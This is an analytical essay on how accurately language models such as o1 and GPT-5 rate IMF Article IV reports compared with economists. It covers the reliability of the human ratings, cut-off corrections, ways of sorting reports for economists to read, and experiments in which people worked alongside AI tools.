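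Reference reports would give the model the standard it lacks. Ganum and Atashbar suggest a library of past reports of known quality, from which a program would pick suitable ones for the model to compare with the new report. The evidence that this would help is indirect. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), a model graded essay answers from a professional finance exam using the official answer key. It graded most of the models that took the exam more harshly than a certified human grader did. The prompt also told it to be strict, so the answer key may not be the reason.

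An Article IV report has no single correct answer to check it against, and comparing it with a poorly chosen reference report could make the models' ratings less accurate. A strong report on Canada's housing market would be a bad standard for Samoa, where the issue was public lending. A library of reference reports would need good and bad examples for different kinds of economy. The bad examples matter most because the models' main fault is that they pass weak reports.

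### Correcting the cut-off

The cheapest remedy leaves the model alone and changes the rating at which a report counts as strong. Suppose economists and a model have both rated six reports:

| Report | Economists | Model | Model's verdict, cut-off 3.0 | Model's verdict, cut-off 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 2.9 | Weak | Weak |
| B | 2.5 | 3.1 | Strong (wrong) | Weak |
| C | 2.8 | 3.2 | Strong (wrong) | Weak |
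| D | 3.1 | 3.4 | Strong | Strong |
| E | 3.4 | 3.5 | Strong | Strong |
| F | 3.7 | 3.6 | Strong | Strong |

Raising the model's cut-off to 3.3 and keeping the economists' at 3.0 corrects both errors. This works because the model ranks these reports in the right order. If the model gave 3.5 to a seventh report that the economists rated 2.6, no cut-off could correct that error without failing report D. The cut-off also needs to be tested on reports that weren't used to choose it.

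Sunkavalli tested a very similar correction on a model that was too harsh. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays and wrongly passed 1 percent. Adjusting for its average error on 100 human-graded essays reduced wrong fails to 10 percent but raised wrong passes to 16 percent. Total errors fell from 57 to 26 percent, a large improvement but still too many for the model to decide alone. Thirty essays were nearly enough to estimate the adjustment.

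Applying the same adjustment to every score works less well when the model's scores have a narrow spread, because the error is larger for weak work than for strong work. Sunkavalli found a clearly narrower spread on two of four sets of English essays, no narrowing on the third and a wider spread on the fourth, so users have to check for narrowing on their own material.

The correction may also fail when the reports or the human standard change. Jain and colleagues corrected the overall share of work that models approve, using each model's known rates of error. With human labels for the feedback from five models, their estimates of the share of valid feedback were off by at most 1.2 percentage points. The IMF figures allow a rough trial of the same idea. Let s be the share of reports that a model rates strong, R its recall and C the share of weak reports it catches. The true share of strong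 reports is then:

P = (s + C − 1) / (R + C − 1)

In 2024, o1 correctly identified 90.3 percent of the strong reports and 57.4 percent of the weak ones, and rated the other 42.6 percent of weak reports strong. In 2022, it rated 67.6 percent of all reports strong. Correcting that figure with the 2024 error rates gives an estimate that (0.676 − 0.426) / (0.903 − 0.426), or 52 percent, of the 2022 reports were strong. The economists rated only 24 percent strong. The estimate was more than twice as high because the method assumes stable error rates, and o1 caught a smaller share of the weak reports in 2022 than in 2024.

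A new model would also need a new cut-off. When Sunkavalli switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points. Grading 20 essays with both the old and new versions was enough to detect four of the five version changes in that study with high probability, but the smallest change required about 100 essays.

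## How far the economists' scores can serve as the right answers

The accuracy figures and the corrections to them count every disagreement with the economists as the model's mistake, though some may not be mistakes. Article IV reports include a Risk Assessment Matrix, a table of the main risks to the forecast with their likelihood and impact. A background paper to the IMF's *2021 Comprehensive Surveillance Review* (2021) found that some reports listed a likely and serious threat to financial stability in this table but did not include it in the main text's assessment of systemic risk. A model that reads the whole PDF may give credit for the table, while an economist may see it as proof that the analysis is poorly integrated. If the model gives 3.2 and the economist 2.7, the study records an error by the model, although a second economist might also have given 3.2.

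### Where the ratings come from

Ganum and Atashbar say only that a group of economists answered the same questionnaire as the models. In *IMF Bilateral Financial Surveillance*, a study for the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, Takagi (2018) describes an earlier internal review, from December 2017. It covered 64 Article IV reports that had gone to the Board between January and September of that year. The reviewers scored each report from 1 to 4 on how well it integrated financial analysis with the analysis of fiscal, monetary and other policies, giving separate scores for the baseline, the risks and the policies. The average was 2.5, down from 2.7 in 2016.

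The 2026 study uses the same scale and three areas as the internal review, and its data also start in 2016. Ganum and Atashbar do not state a link, but their figures are consistent with one. Their sample has 59 reports from 2017, and the share that the economists rated strong fell between 2016 and 2017, as the average in the internal review did. The early ratings therefore probably come from the Fund's monitoring of its macrofinancial programme. If so, the first years cover mainly countries in the pilot, which would explain why the sample has so few reports from those years.

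To monitor a programme, the Fund could tolerate some imprecision in individual ratings, because it needed a reliable average and errors largely cancel out over 64 reports. Ganum and Atashbar compare one report at a time, so the errors do not cancel out in their comparison.

The 2017 review also shows that the average score can fall even if no country team's work gets worse. The pilot had roughly doubled to 128 countries, and the lower scores were concentrated among the newly added ones. The reviewers suggested several reasons for the lower scores, including less help from the specialist departments, competition from other pilot projects and high staff turnover.

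### Counting paragraphs

Takagi also tried a method that leaves less room for judgement, counting the macrofinancial paragraphs in 120 reports on 40 countries from 2011, 2014 and 2017. A paragraph counted only if it explicitly linked a financial issue to the real economy or to macroeconomic policy. One on rising house prices, for example, had to connect them to something like the banks' balance sheets.

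About 25 percent of all paragraphs discussed the financial sector, but only 3.2 percent discussed a macrofinancial link. Takagi found no such paragraph in 36 of the reports and only one in another 30. (The yearly figures in the paper's appendix add up to 38 reports with none, so even a count can contain slips.)

The rule is explicit enough that a second reader should get nearly the same count, but the count does not measure quality. Takagi found that most reports only mentioned the links and about 15 percent discussed them fully. A low count can also be appropriate. The share of macrofinancial paragraphs in reports on G7 countries fell between 2011 and 2017, probably because the financial sector had become a less pressing concern after the crisis.

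The result also depends on which documents the reader includes. Takagi found no overall increase in coverage of the financial sector between 2011 and 2017. A later study for the same office, *The IMF and Its Mandate* (Towe, 2024), found a significant increase after the Fund's reforms. Towe also counted paragraphs in the Selected Issues Papers, the background studies that accompany many reports, so the two findings need not conflict.

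### The 2021 assessment

The background paper from 2021 used a method between counting and rating. Fund staff assessed reports on 93 economies from 2014, 2017 and 2019. A program first extracted the sentences that contained words from a long list, such as "credit gap" or "stress testing". The assessors then read these sentences in context and decided whether the report had a well-articulated view of systemic risk. To qualify, a report had to do at least one of the following:

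- mention systemic risk explicitly, with its level, direction and sources;
- give a view on the financial system's overall vulnerabilities and its resilience to shocks;
- explain how a shock could damage the financial system and what that would do to the economy.

The report also had to support its view with data or an analytical tool. It did not have to use the words "systemic risk".

At least two assessors reviewed each report independently to make the results less subjective. The IMF did not publish how often they agreed. That figure would have been the best available guide to how reliably Fund economists judge these reports.

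The results give the economists' ratings some support. In both exercises, reports on advanced economies and on countries with a recent FSAP did better. The economists in Ganum and Atashbar's study rated the smallest share of reports strong in 2019, and the other exercise found that fewer reports on emerging and developing economies had a well-articulated view that year than in the earlier years. These similar patterns from different methods are evidence that the ratings are right on average, although some of the same staff may have worked on both exercises. The ratings could still be wrong about many individual reports.

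### How often two economists would agree

Ganum and Atashbar do not say how many economists scored each report, or how often two economists would agree. Suppose a model puts 75 of 100 reports on the same side of the cut-off as one economist does. If a second economist would match the first on 80 reports, the model does almost as well as a colleague would, but if the second would match on 95, the model does much worse.

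The agreement between economists also affects how often the model is likely to be right. Assume that every report really is strong or weak, and that each economist classifies it correctly with probability r, independently of the others. Two economists agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

If the model is right with probability m, it matches an economist in the same two situations:

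match = m × r + (1 − m) × (1 − r)

m = (match + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

For a model that matches one economist 75 percent of the time, this gives:

| | Economists agree 80% of the time | Economists agree 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is right | 89% | 97% |
| A perfect model would match an economist | 89% | 97% |
| The model is right | 82% | 76% |

A match rate of 75 percent understates the model's accuracy by about seven points if economists often disagree, and is nearly correct if they rarely do. This calculation assumes that the model and the economist make mistakes independently. If confident writing tends to mislead both, they will sometimes make the same mistake, and the model's true accuracy will be lower than the estimate in the table.

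Using more economists would make the standard more reliable. A majority vote of three economists, each right 89 percent of the time, would be right 96 percent of the time.

Reviewers for scientific conferences also judge long technical documents and sort them into two groups, and their agreement has been measured. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analyses a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which the organisers sent 10 percent of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 23 percent of these papers, and about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the process had been run again.

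Those two figures imply that each committee accepted about 23 percent of the papers. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would disagree on about 35 percent of papers, so the committees' Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.35. The kappa between o1 and the economists on the 2024 reports was 0.49. The Fund's economists probably agree with each other more than the committees did, since they work for one institution and answer the same questionnaire. But the experiment shows that we can't assume experts agree closely.

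Indirect evidence suggests that the economists' ratings are not mostly noise. In one of Ganum and Atashbar's regressions, the country, the year and the level of government debt together account for 68 percent of the variation in the ratings. Part of that fit is automatic, because the regression has a separate term for each of 141 countries and only 497 ratings. The standard adjustment for the number of terms lowers the figure to about 54 percent. If economists rated reports almost at random, ratings of the same country in different years would not be so similar. However, the similarity could also come from a reviewer's settled opinion of a country.

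The same correction gives about 76 percent for GPT-4.1. The economists' ratings of a country therefore vary more from report to report than GPT-4.1's do, either because the economists notice real changes that GPT-4.1's ratings don't reflect or because they are less consistent.

The Fund could settle much of this with little effort by having a second economist rate 60 of the reports without seeing the first scores. That would be enough to distinguish 80 percent agreement from 95 percent.

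### Private knowledge

The models had only the published document, but Ganum and Atashbar point out that the economists may know things about a country or report that are not in the text.

Fund staff probably know more than they write. In a survey that Takagi cites, 46 percent of staff respondents considered financial surveillance more market-sensitive than the Fund's other surveillance, and saw a need for care in discussing sensitive topics in staff documents. A frank paragraph about a weak bank could start a run on that bank. An experienced reviewer may recognise a serious warning in a cautious sentence that a model interprets literally.

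But this explains why the models are generous only if the private knowledge is mostly unfavourable. Some of it should raise the economists' ratings. A reviewer may know that a country has no reliable data on house prices and excuse a thin analysis, or may have read a passage that the government had deleted before publication. If favourable and unfavourable knowledge were equally common, the economists' ratings would differ from the models' in both directions, and the two averages would be about the same.

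Knowing what a report leaves out mainly lowers a reviewer's score. A reviewer who knows that a country's largest bank is in trouble will mark down a report that doesn't mention it, but a model without that information may rate the same report as complete. This could explain part of the gap, especially for countries that get little news coverage.

Missing private knowledge cannot explain all of the models' generosity, because the models lacked the same knowledge but were not equally generous. In 2024, o1 rated 91 reports strong and GPT-4o rated 127 strong. The difference of 36 reports must come from something other than missing information, whether the model or the prompt.

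The regressions also partly test whether knowing how a report was drafted influenced the economists' scores. Some reports went through a specialised macrofinancial review during drafting, and the economists may have known which ones, or even taken part. But GPT-4.1, which presumably had no information about the review, rated these reports higher by nearly as much as the economists did. When the regressions include the other characteristics too, the difference falls to 0.03 points for the economists and 0.05 for GPT-4.1, neither distinguishable from zero. So there is no sign that the economists gave reports higher scores because they knew about the review.

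A direct test would be to give the published reports to economists who have never worked on those countries. If their ratings were closer to the models' ratings than the original economists' were, private knowledge would explain part of the difference.

### Why there were more strong reports after 2022

The economists rated 24 percent of reports strong in 2022, 47 percent in 2023 and 54 percent in 2024. The reports may have improved, the sample may have changed, or the economists may have become more lenient.

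It is plausible that the reports improved, as Ganum and Atashbar also suggest, given the timing of the IMF's 2022 guidance. The guidance introduced the systemic risk requirement and a new process for bringing FSAP findings into Article IV reports. It came out in June, too late for many of that year's reports, so 2023 was the first full year in which it applied.

The change in the mix of countries should have lowered the economists' average rating by about 0.07 points rather than raised it, given the average differences in their ratings between country groups. Low-income countries, which tend to get lower ratings, rose from 20 percent of the sample in 2022 to 29 percent in 2024, while advanced economies fell from 35 to 26 percent.

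Sampling alone is a poor explanation for the rise in strong reports, from about 17 in 2022 to 55 in 2023. The sample grew from 71 reports to 118, and the Fund may have added better ones. But if 71 of the 2023 reports had included only 17 strong ones, as in 2022, 38 of the other 47 would have had to be strong. That is 81 percent, far above the share of strong reports in any year.

It is harder to rule out that the reviewers became more lenient. Each model applied the same prompt to every year's reports, so it provides a fixed, though imperfect, standard of comparison. If the strong and weak reports of 2023 had resembled those of 2022, o1 would have rated about 77 percent of the 2023 reports strong, but it rated only 66 percent strong. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives 76 percent, but the actual figure was 64 percent.

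This is evidence against a broad improvement visible in the text. The reports could still have improved in ways the models overlook, for example by connecting the growth forecast more convincingly with the banks' ability to lend. But if the reviewers did become more lenient, the models were more accurate on the later reports partly because the reviewers' standard had moved closer to theirs.

The economists' yes/no answers for 2022 to 2024 could help decide between the two explanations. If many more reports met the systemic risk requirement or used FSAP findings in 2023, that would suggest the reports had improved. The Fund could also ask its current reviewers to rate some reports from 2018 and 2022 again. They would recognise the year from the forecasts, but if they rated the same text higher than before, that would still be a clear sign of leniency.

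### What the repeat runs show

Nobody appears to have tested whether the economists would give a report the same rating twice. When Ganum and Atashbar ran 35 reports through two of the models again, GPT-4.1 changed about 100 of its 1,400 yes/no answers and GPT-4o changed about 180. They conclude that the results may be reproducible enough for a large-scale review, which is reasonable for the yes/no questions.

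A model can repeat a wrong rating as easily as a right one, so consistent ratings are not necessarily accurate. On the second run, 88 percent of GPT-4o's ratings and 83 percent of GPT-4.1's stayed on the same side of 3. But GPT-4o rated 95 percent of the 2024 reports strong. A program that assigned "strong" at random to that share of reports would give 91 percent of them the same label on both runs (0.955² + 0.045² ≈ 0.91), so GPT-4o's 88 percent is no better than chance. GPT-4.1 rated 69 percent of the 2024 reports strong, and a random program with that share would give the same label only 57 percent of the time. GPT-4.1's 83 percent therefore shows that it responds to something stable in the reports, though not necessarily to the quality of the analysis.

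## What kind of help the results support

Ganum and Atashbar conclude that language models can help economists review Article IV reports but "cannot yet substitute for expert economic analysis". They suggest using models as preliminary reviewers or for second opinions, to save staff time on routine work and make assessments more consistent. That could mean several different jobs, and the 2024 results support some better than others. A model could:

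- fill in the yes/no part of the questionnaire;
- sort the reports, so that economists read the likely weak ones first;
- give a second opinion on a report that an economist has already rated;
- rate reports alone.

### Filling in the yes/no questions

If GPT-5 had answered the 40 yes/no questions for all 133 reports from 2024, about 1,000 of its 5,320 answers would have differed from the economists'. The wrong "no" answers would take the most time to find, because checking a "no" means searching the report, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

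The Fund could instead divide the questionnaire, using the models for questions on analytical tools and FSAP findings, where they had an 84 percent chance of matching the economists, and people for questions on structural vulnerabilities, where the chance was 62 percent. A sensible rule would be to use a model for a question only if it agrees with an economist about as often as a second economist would. To apply this rule, the Fund would need a second set of human answers.

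### Sorting reports for human reading

If economists had read only the 42 reports from 2024 that o1 rated below 3, they would have found 35 of the 61 weak reports, compared with about 19 if they had picked 42 at random. They would have missed the other 26 weak reports, which were among the 91 reports they didn't read.

A random sample of those 91 would turn up about three more weak reports for every ten read:

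| Economists read | Reports read | Weak reports found | Found by reading as many at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those o1 rated weak | 42 | 35 (57%) | 19 |
| Those plus 15 others | 57 | 39 (64%) | 26 |
| Those plus 30 others | 72 | 44 (71%) | 33 |
| Those plus 60 others | 102 | 52 (85%) | 47 |
| All | 133 | 61 (100%) | 61 |

Sorting therefore helps most when economists have time for only a third to a half of the reports. To find 90 percent of the weak ones, they would still have to read about 112 of the 133.

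The random sample also gives an estimate of how many weak reports the model has let through. With a sample of 30 reports, the estimate would be about 26 weak reports, give or take 12. The Fund would need to repeat this check every year because the number can change a lot. Of the reports that o1 rated strong, 65 percent were weak in 2022 and 29 percent in 2024.

GPT-5 would produce a shorter, more reliable list of 28 reports, 26 of them weak. That would suit a department with time to check only a few reports, but the 105 reports left off the list would include 35 weak ones. Raising the cut-off for either model would lengthen its list and could catch more weak reports.

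IMF researchers already work this way on another task. In May 2026 the IMF (2026) published an update of its database of systemic banking crises. The researchers used "textual tools" to screen for possible crises, then checked whether each one met their definition. It is unclear from the summary whether the tools were language models. As with the reports, checking removes false alarms but cannot recover a crisis that the screening missed.

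### Giving a second opinion

Here an economist rates the report first and looks again if the model disagrees. In 2024, o1 and the economists put 33 reports, a quarter of the total, on different sides of the cut-off.

The study cannot show whether a second opinion from a model would improve the ratings, because it treats the economists as right every time. Ganum and Atashbar suggest that future research break down the differences between models and economists to see whether the models are useful for second opinions. In their conclusion, they still recommend using the models this way.

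The answer again depends on how often two economists would agree. With the same assumptions as before, a rough calculation gives:

| Two economists would agree on | o1 is right when it disagrees with one | Of the 33 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of reports | 37% of the time | About 12 |
| 95% of reports | 8% of the time | About 3 |

In the first case, rechecking 33 reports could correct about a dozen ratings. In the second, it could correct about three, and the model's output might lead economists to change some of the 30 ratings they had got right.

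The calculation assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely, but o1 gave the higher rating in 26 of the 33 disagreements. Because o1's low ratings are more reliable than its high ones, the seven reports it rated weak and the economists rated strong would be the best to look at again.

### Rating reports alone

With o1 as the only reviewer, 68 percent of the 2024 reports would have counted as strong instead of 54 percent. The teams behind 26 weak reports would have heard that their analysis was good enough.

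The Fund also could not rely on o1 alone to track how the average report changes over time. o1 rated the same share of reports as strong in 2022 and 2024, while the share that economists rated as strong more than doubled. The Fund could see this difference only because it had the human ratings.

### Economists working with a model

Ganum and Atashbar compared economists and models that worked separately. They did not measure how much time a model saves or whether economists judge better when they can see its answer. An economist who distrusts the model may read the whole report anyway and save no time. Too much trust in the model may lead an economist to copy its generous ratings.

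Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation*, tested people and a model together on a similar task. Three financial analysts at the Federal Reserve answered up to 30 questions on each of several large European banks, using the banks' public documents, which can run to thousands of pages per bank. Each answer was a yes or no, a category or an exact figure. Botti and colleagues judged the answers against those of an earlier research team, which had used a slower process with several levels of review.

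The analysts' tool searched the documents for the 20 most relevant passages and gave only those to the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A script randomly assigned each question to one of two conditions. In one, the analysts searched the PDFs themselves. In the other, they asked the tool once and had to base their answer on its reply. At least two weeks later, they returned to the questions from the second condition and could ask follow-up questions or open the documents.

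| | Without the tool | Tool's first reply only | Free use of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per question | 4.0 | About 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Correct, all questions | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| Correct, yes/no | 63% | 77% | 84% |
| Correct, category | 29% | 36% | 41% |
| Correct, exact figure | 66% | 68% | 77% |
| Correct, most complex questions | 35% | 33% | 41% |

Botti and colleagues report that the tool's first reply took 0.3 minutes on average, but this cannot be right because the shortest time they recorded was 0.5 minutes. Their averages for each analyst imply about 0.6 minutes, which means the tool made the work about seven times faster. For the earlier team's full set of 150 questions on each of 29 banks, the tool would cut about 248 hours from a 290-hour first pass, rather than the 268 hours they estimate.

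Free use of the tool made the analysts' answers significantly more accurate. The smaller gain from using only its first reply could be due to chance. Some of the gain from free use may come from practice, since the analysts had seen those questions before.

The effect varied greatly between the analysts. One, who scored highest on a quiz about AI tools, went from 33 percent correct without the tool to 75 percent with free use. Another, who scored best on the subject matter and worst on AI, fell from 73 percent to 67. That drop is about three answers, so it could be due to chance. Still, this analyst may be the closest match to an IMF economist, who knows the subject well and has less to gain from help.

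The results also show a sign of over-reliance. On the most complex questions, the analysts with free use got 59 percent wrong but opened the documents for only 39 percent. So they answered at least 20 percent of these questions wrong without checking the source. But opening the documents might not have helped, because the analysts did no better on such questions when they worked from the documents alone.

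The experiment tested finding information, so it is more relevant to the yes/no questions than to the ratings. The Fund could run a similar one on ratings by giving economists the same reports and showing a randomly chosen group the model's ratings as well. It would need to record how long each economist took and have a separate panel decide the correct ratings. The most useful cases would be weak reports that the model had rated 3 or higher. If the economists who saw the model's ratings rated these reports higher than the others did, the difference would measure over-reliance.

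### Correcting statistics with a checked sample

For some purposes the Fund needs only a total or an average, such as the share of strong reports in a year. A model can then label all the reports while economists label a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the model is on average. Ludwig and colleagues explain how to remove that error. For a share, the calculation is:

corrected share = model's share in all reports − (model's share in the sample − economists' share in the sample)

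In 2024, o1 rated 91 of the 133 reports strong, or 68.4 percent. If economists rated a random sample of 40 of them and found 22 strong, while o1 had rated 27 of the same 40 strong, the model's estimated error would be 5/40, or 12.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from o1's share would give a corrected share of 55.9 percent. The economists actually rated 54.1 percent of all 133 reports strong.

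The same method can correct a difference between groups. On average, the economists rated reports on low-income countries 0.77 points below those on advanced economies, while the gap in o1's ratings was only 0.40. The model's error (its rating minus the economists') is 0.37 points higher for low-income countries. Subtracting 0.37 from −0.40 gives the economists' figure of −0.77. In practice, a researcher would estimate the 0.37 from the sample. Ludwig and colleagues' printed formula has a plus sign here, but their text and their definition of the error both call for subtraction.

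They tested the correction by estimating how the topic of a bill in the US Congress was related to characteristics of its sponsor, such as party. They used descriptions of bills that trained annotators had already sorted by topic. For each combination of topic, sponsor characteristic, model and prompt, they ran 1,000 trials. In each trial, they drew 5,000 bills, had a model label them all and used the human labels for only 250. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased. The corrected estimates were reliably unbiased and, on average, closer to the truth than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Samples of only 125 bills gave similar results.

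The gain would be much smaller for the IMF ratings. Based on o1's errors in 2024, the correction would make the estimate only as precise as if the economists had rated 44 reports instead of 40. The model's labels improve precision only if its errors vary less from report to report than the economists' labels do. In the example above, the economists' sample alone gives 22/40, or 55 percent, which happens to be closer to the true figure than the corrected share is.

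On some yes/no questions, the simple correction could make the estimate less precise. Suppose a model is wrong 19 percent of the time, as GPT-5 was on average. If economists answer yes for half of the reports, the model's answers reduce the variance of the estimate by about a quarter. But if they answer yes for 85 percent, the economists' sample alone gives a more precise estimate. The method is more attractive for a set of thousands of reports, like the one in the study of the Fund's budget advice, because economists cannot read them all.

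The economists have to choose the sample at random and label it without seeing the model's answers. They could not use only the reports that o1 rated weak, because its errors on those differ from its errors on the rest. The correction applies only to the overall percentage, so the Fund would know that about 56 percent of reports were strong, but not which ones.

Ludwig and colleagues point out that the correction also addresses the risk that a researcher will try models and prompts until one gives the result they want. With the correction, every model and prompt estimates the same quantity, the one that people would get by labelling all the texts. A yearly series could therefore stay comparable when the Fund changes models, provided that economists check a new sample and apply the same standard as before.

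### What the IMF does with language models

The IMF's AI tools have moved from pilots to "scaled deployment", according to its *FY2027-FY2029 Medium-Term Budget* (2026). Its examples include Microsoft Copilot 365, an office assistant; a Guidance Note Bot from the Strategy, Policy, and Review Department, which also produced Ganum and Atashbar's paper; and tools named Talk2Manuals and FRIDA. The IMF does not explain what these tools do, but some of the names suggest that staff use them to look up internal rules. Looking up rules is closer to finding what a report covers than to judging its quality, and the IMF's summary of its AI work does not mention rating staff reports.

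The Fund plans to spend only a small part of its capital budget on AI. It has set aside $4.7 million of $129.4 million for the financial year that began in May 2026, and $3 million for each of the following two years. Cybersecurity gets $12.5 million in the first year. The AI figures exclude staff time, and the Fund budgets for cloud licences separately.

Saving time matters to the IMF because its administrative budget is about the same in real terms as it was two decades ago, and some staff still work a lot of overtime. The IMF plans to adopt an "AI value calculator", but it does not explain how this will work. For reviews of Article IV reports, the calculator would need the number of hours an economist saves after checking the model's work. Ganum and Atashbar did not measure this.

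The IMF's current review of its surveillance, the *2026 Comprehensive Surveillance Review*, will assess how surveillance has performed since 2021 and set priorities for the next five to ten years, according to the notice for its public consultation. A February briefing to the Executive Board outlined three directions: policy advice for resilience and growth, better advice on managing risks, and analysis of external imbalances and spillovers between countries. None of these concerns using AI to review reports. The Bretton Woods Committee mentions AI in its notice about the review, but as a subject on which the Fund may advise its members.

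A separate review of the FSAP is more relevant to what the questionnaire measures. The IMF says it will consider how to deepen macrofinancial analysis and which countries must have the assessments. If the Fund changes what it expects from a report, the questions and the worked examples in the prompt would have to change, and the 2024 accuracy figures would not apply to the new questionnaire.

### Whether the results hold for later models

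Stronger models have come out since GPT-5, and the Federal Reserve experiment used an older one, from June 2024. Ganum and Atashbar expect the models' abilities to keep changing and recommend retesting them periodically.

Later models may well do better, as they did on JudgeBench, but newer models are not always better judges of reports. GPT-5 was no more accurate than o1, and the 2026 models that reviewed conference papers could not distinguish the best accepted papers from the rest.

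A new test would be cheap if economists have already rated the reports, since running the model costs little. Reports from 2025 would be best, because nobody has used them to improve the prompt. The old reports would still be useful for comparing a new model with o1 and GPT-5, since the Fund presumably still has those models' ratings.

One year's reports would be enough to detect a large improvement. Suppose a new model and o1 both rate 133 reports, and exactly one of the two agrees with the economists on 25 of them. If the new model agrees on 19 of those and o1 on the other 6, the new model is about 10 percentage points more accurate, and chance would produce a gap at least that large in either direction only about 1.5 percent of the time. If the split is 16 to 9, the new model is about 5 points more accurate, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 23 percent of the time.

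As models improve, the economists' inconsistency will limit what the test can measure. If two economists would agree on only 80 percent of reports, a model that matched one of them 89 percent of the time could be perfect, or it could have learned the economists' mistakes. To tell which, the Fund would need several economists to rate each report independently and then settle their disagreements.
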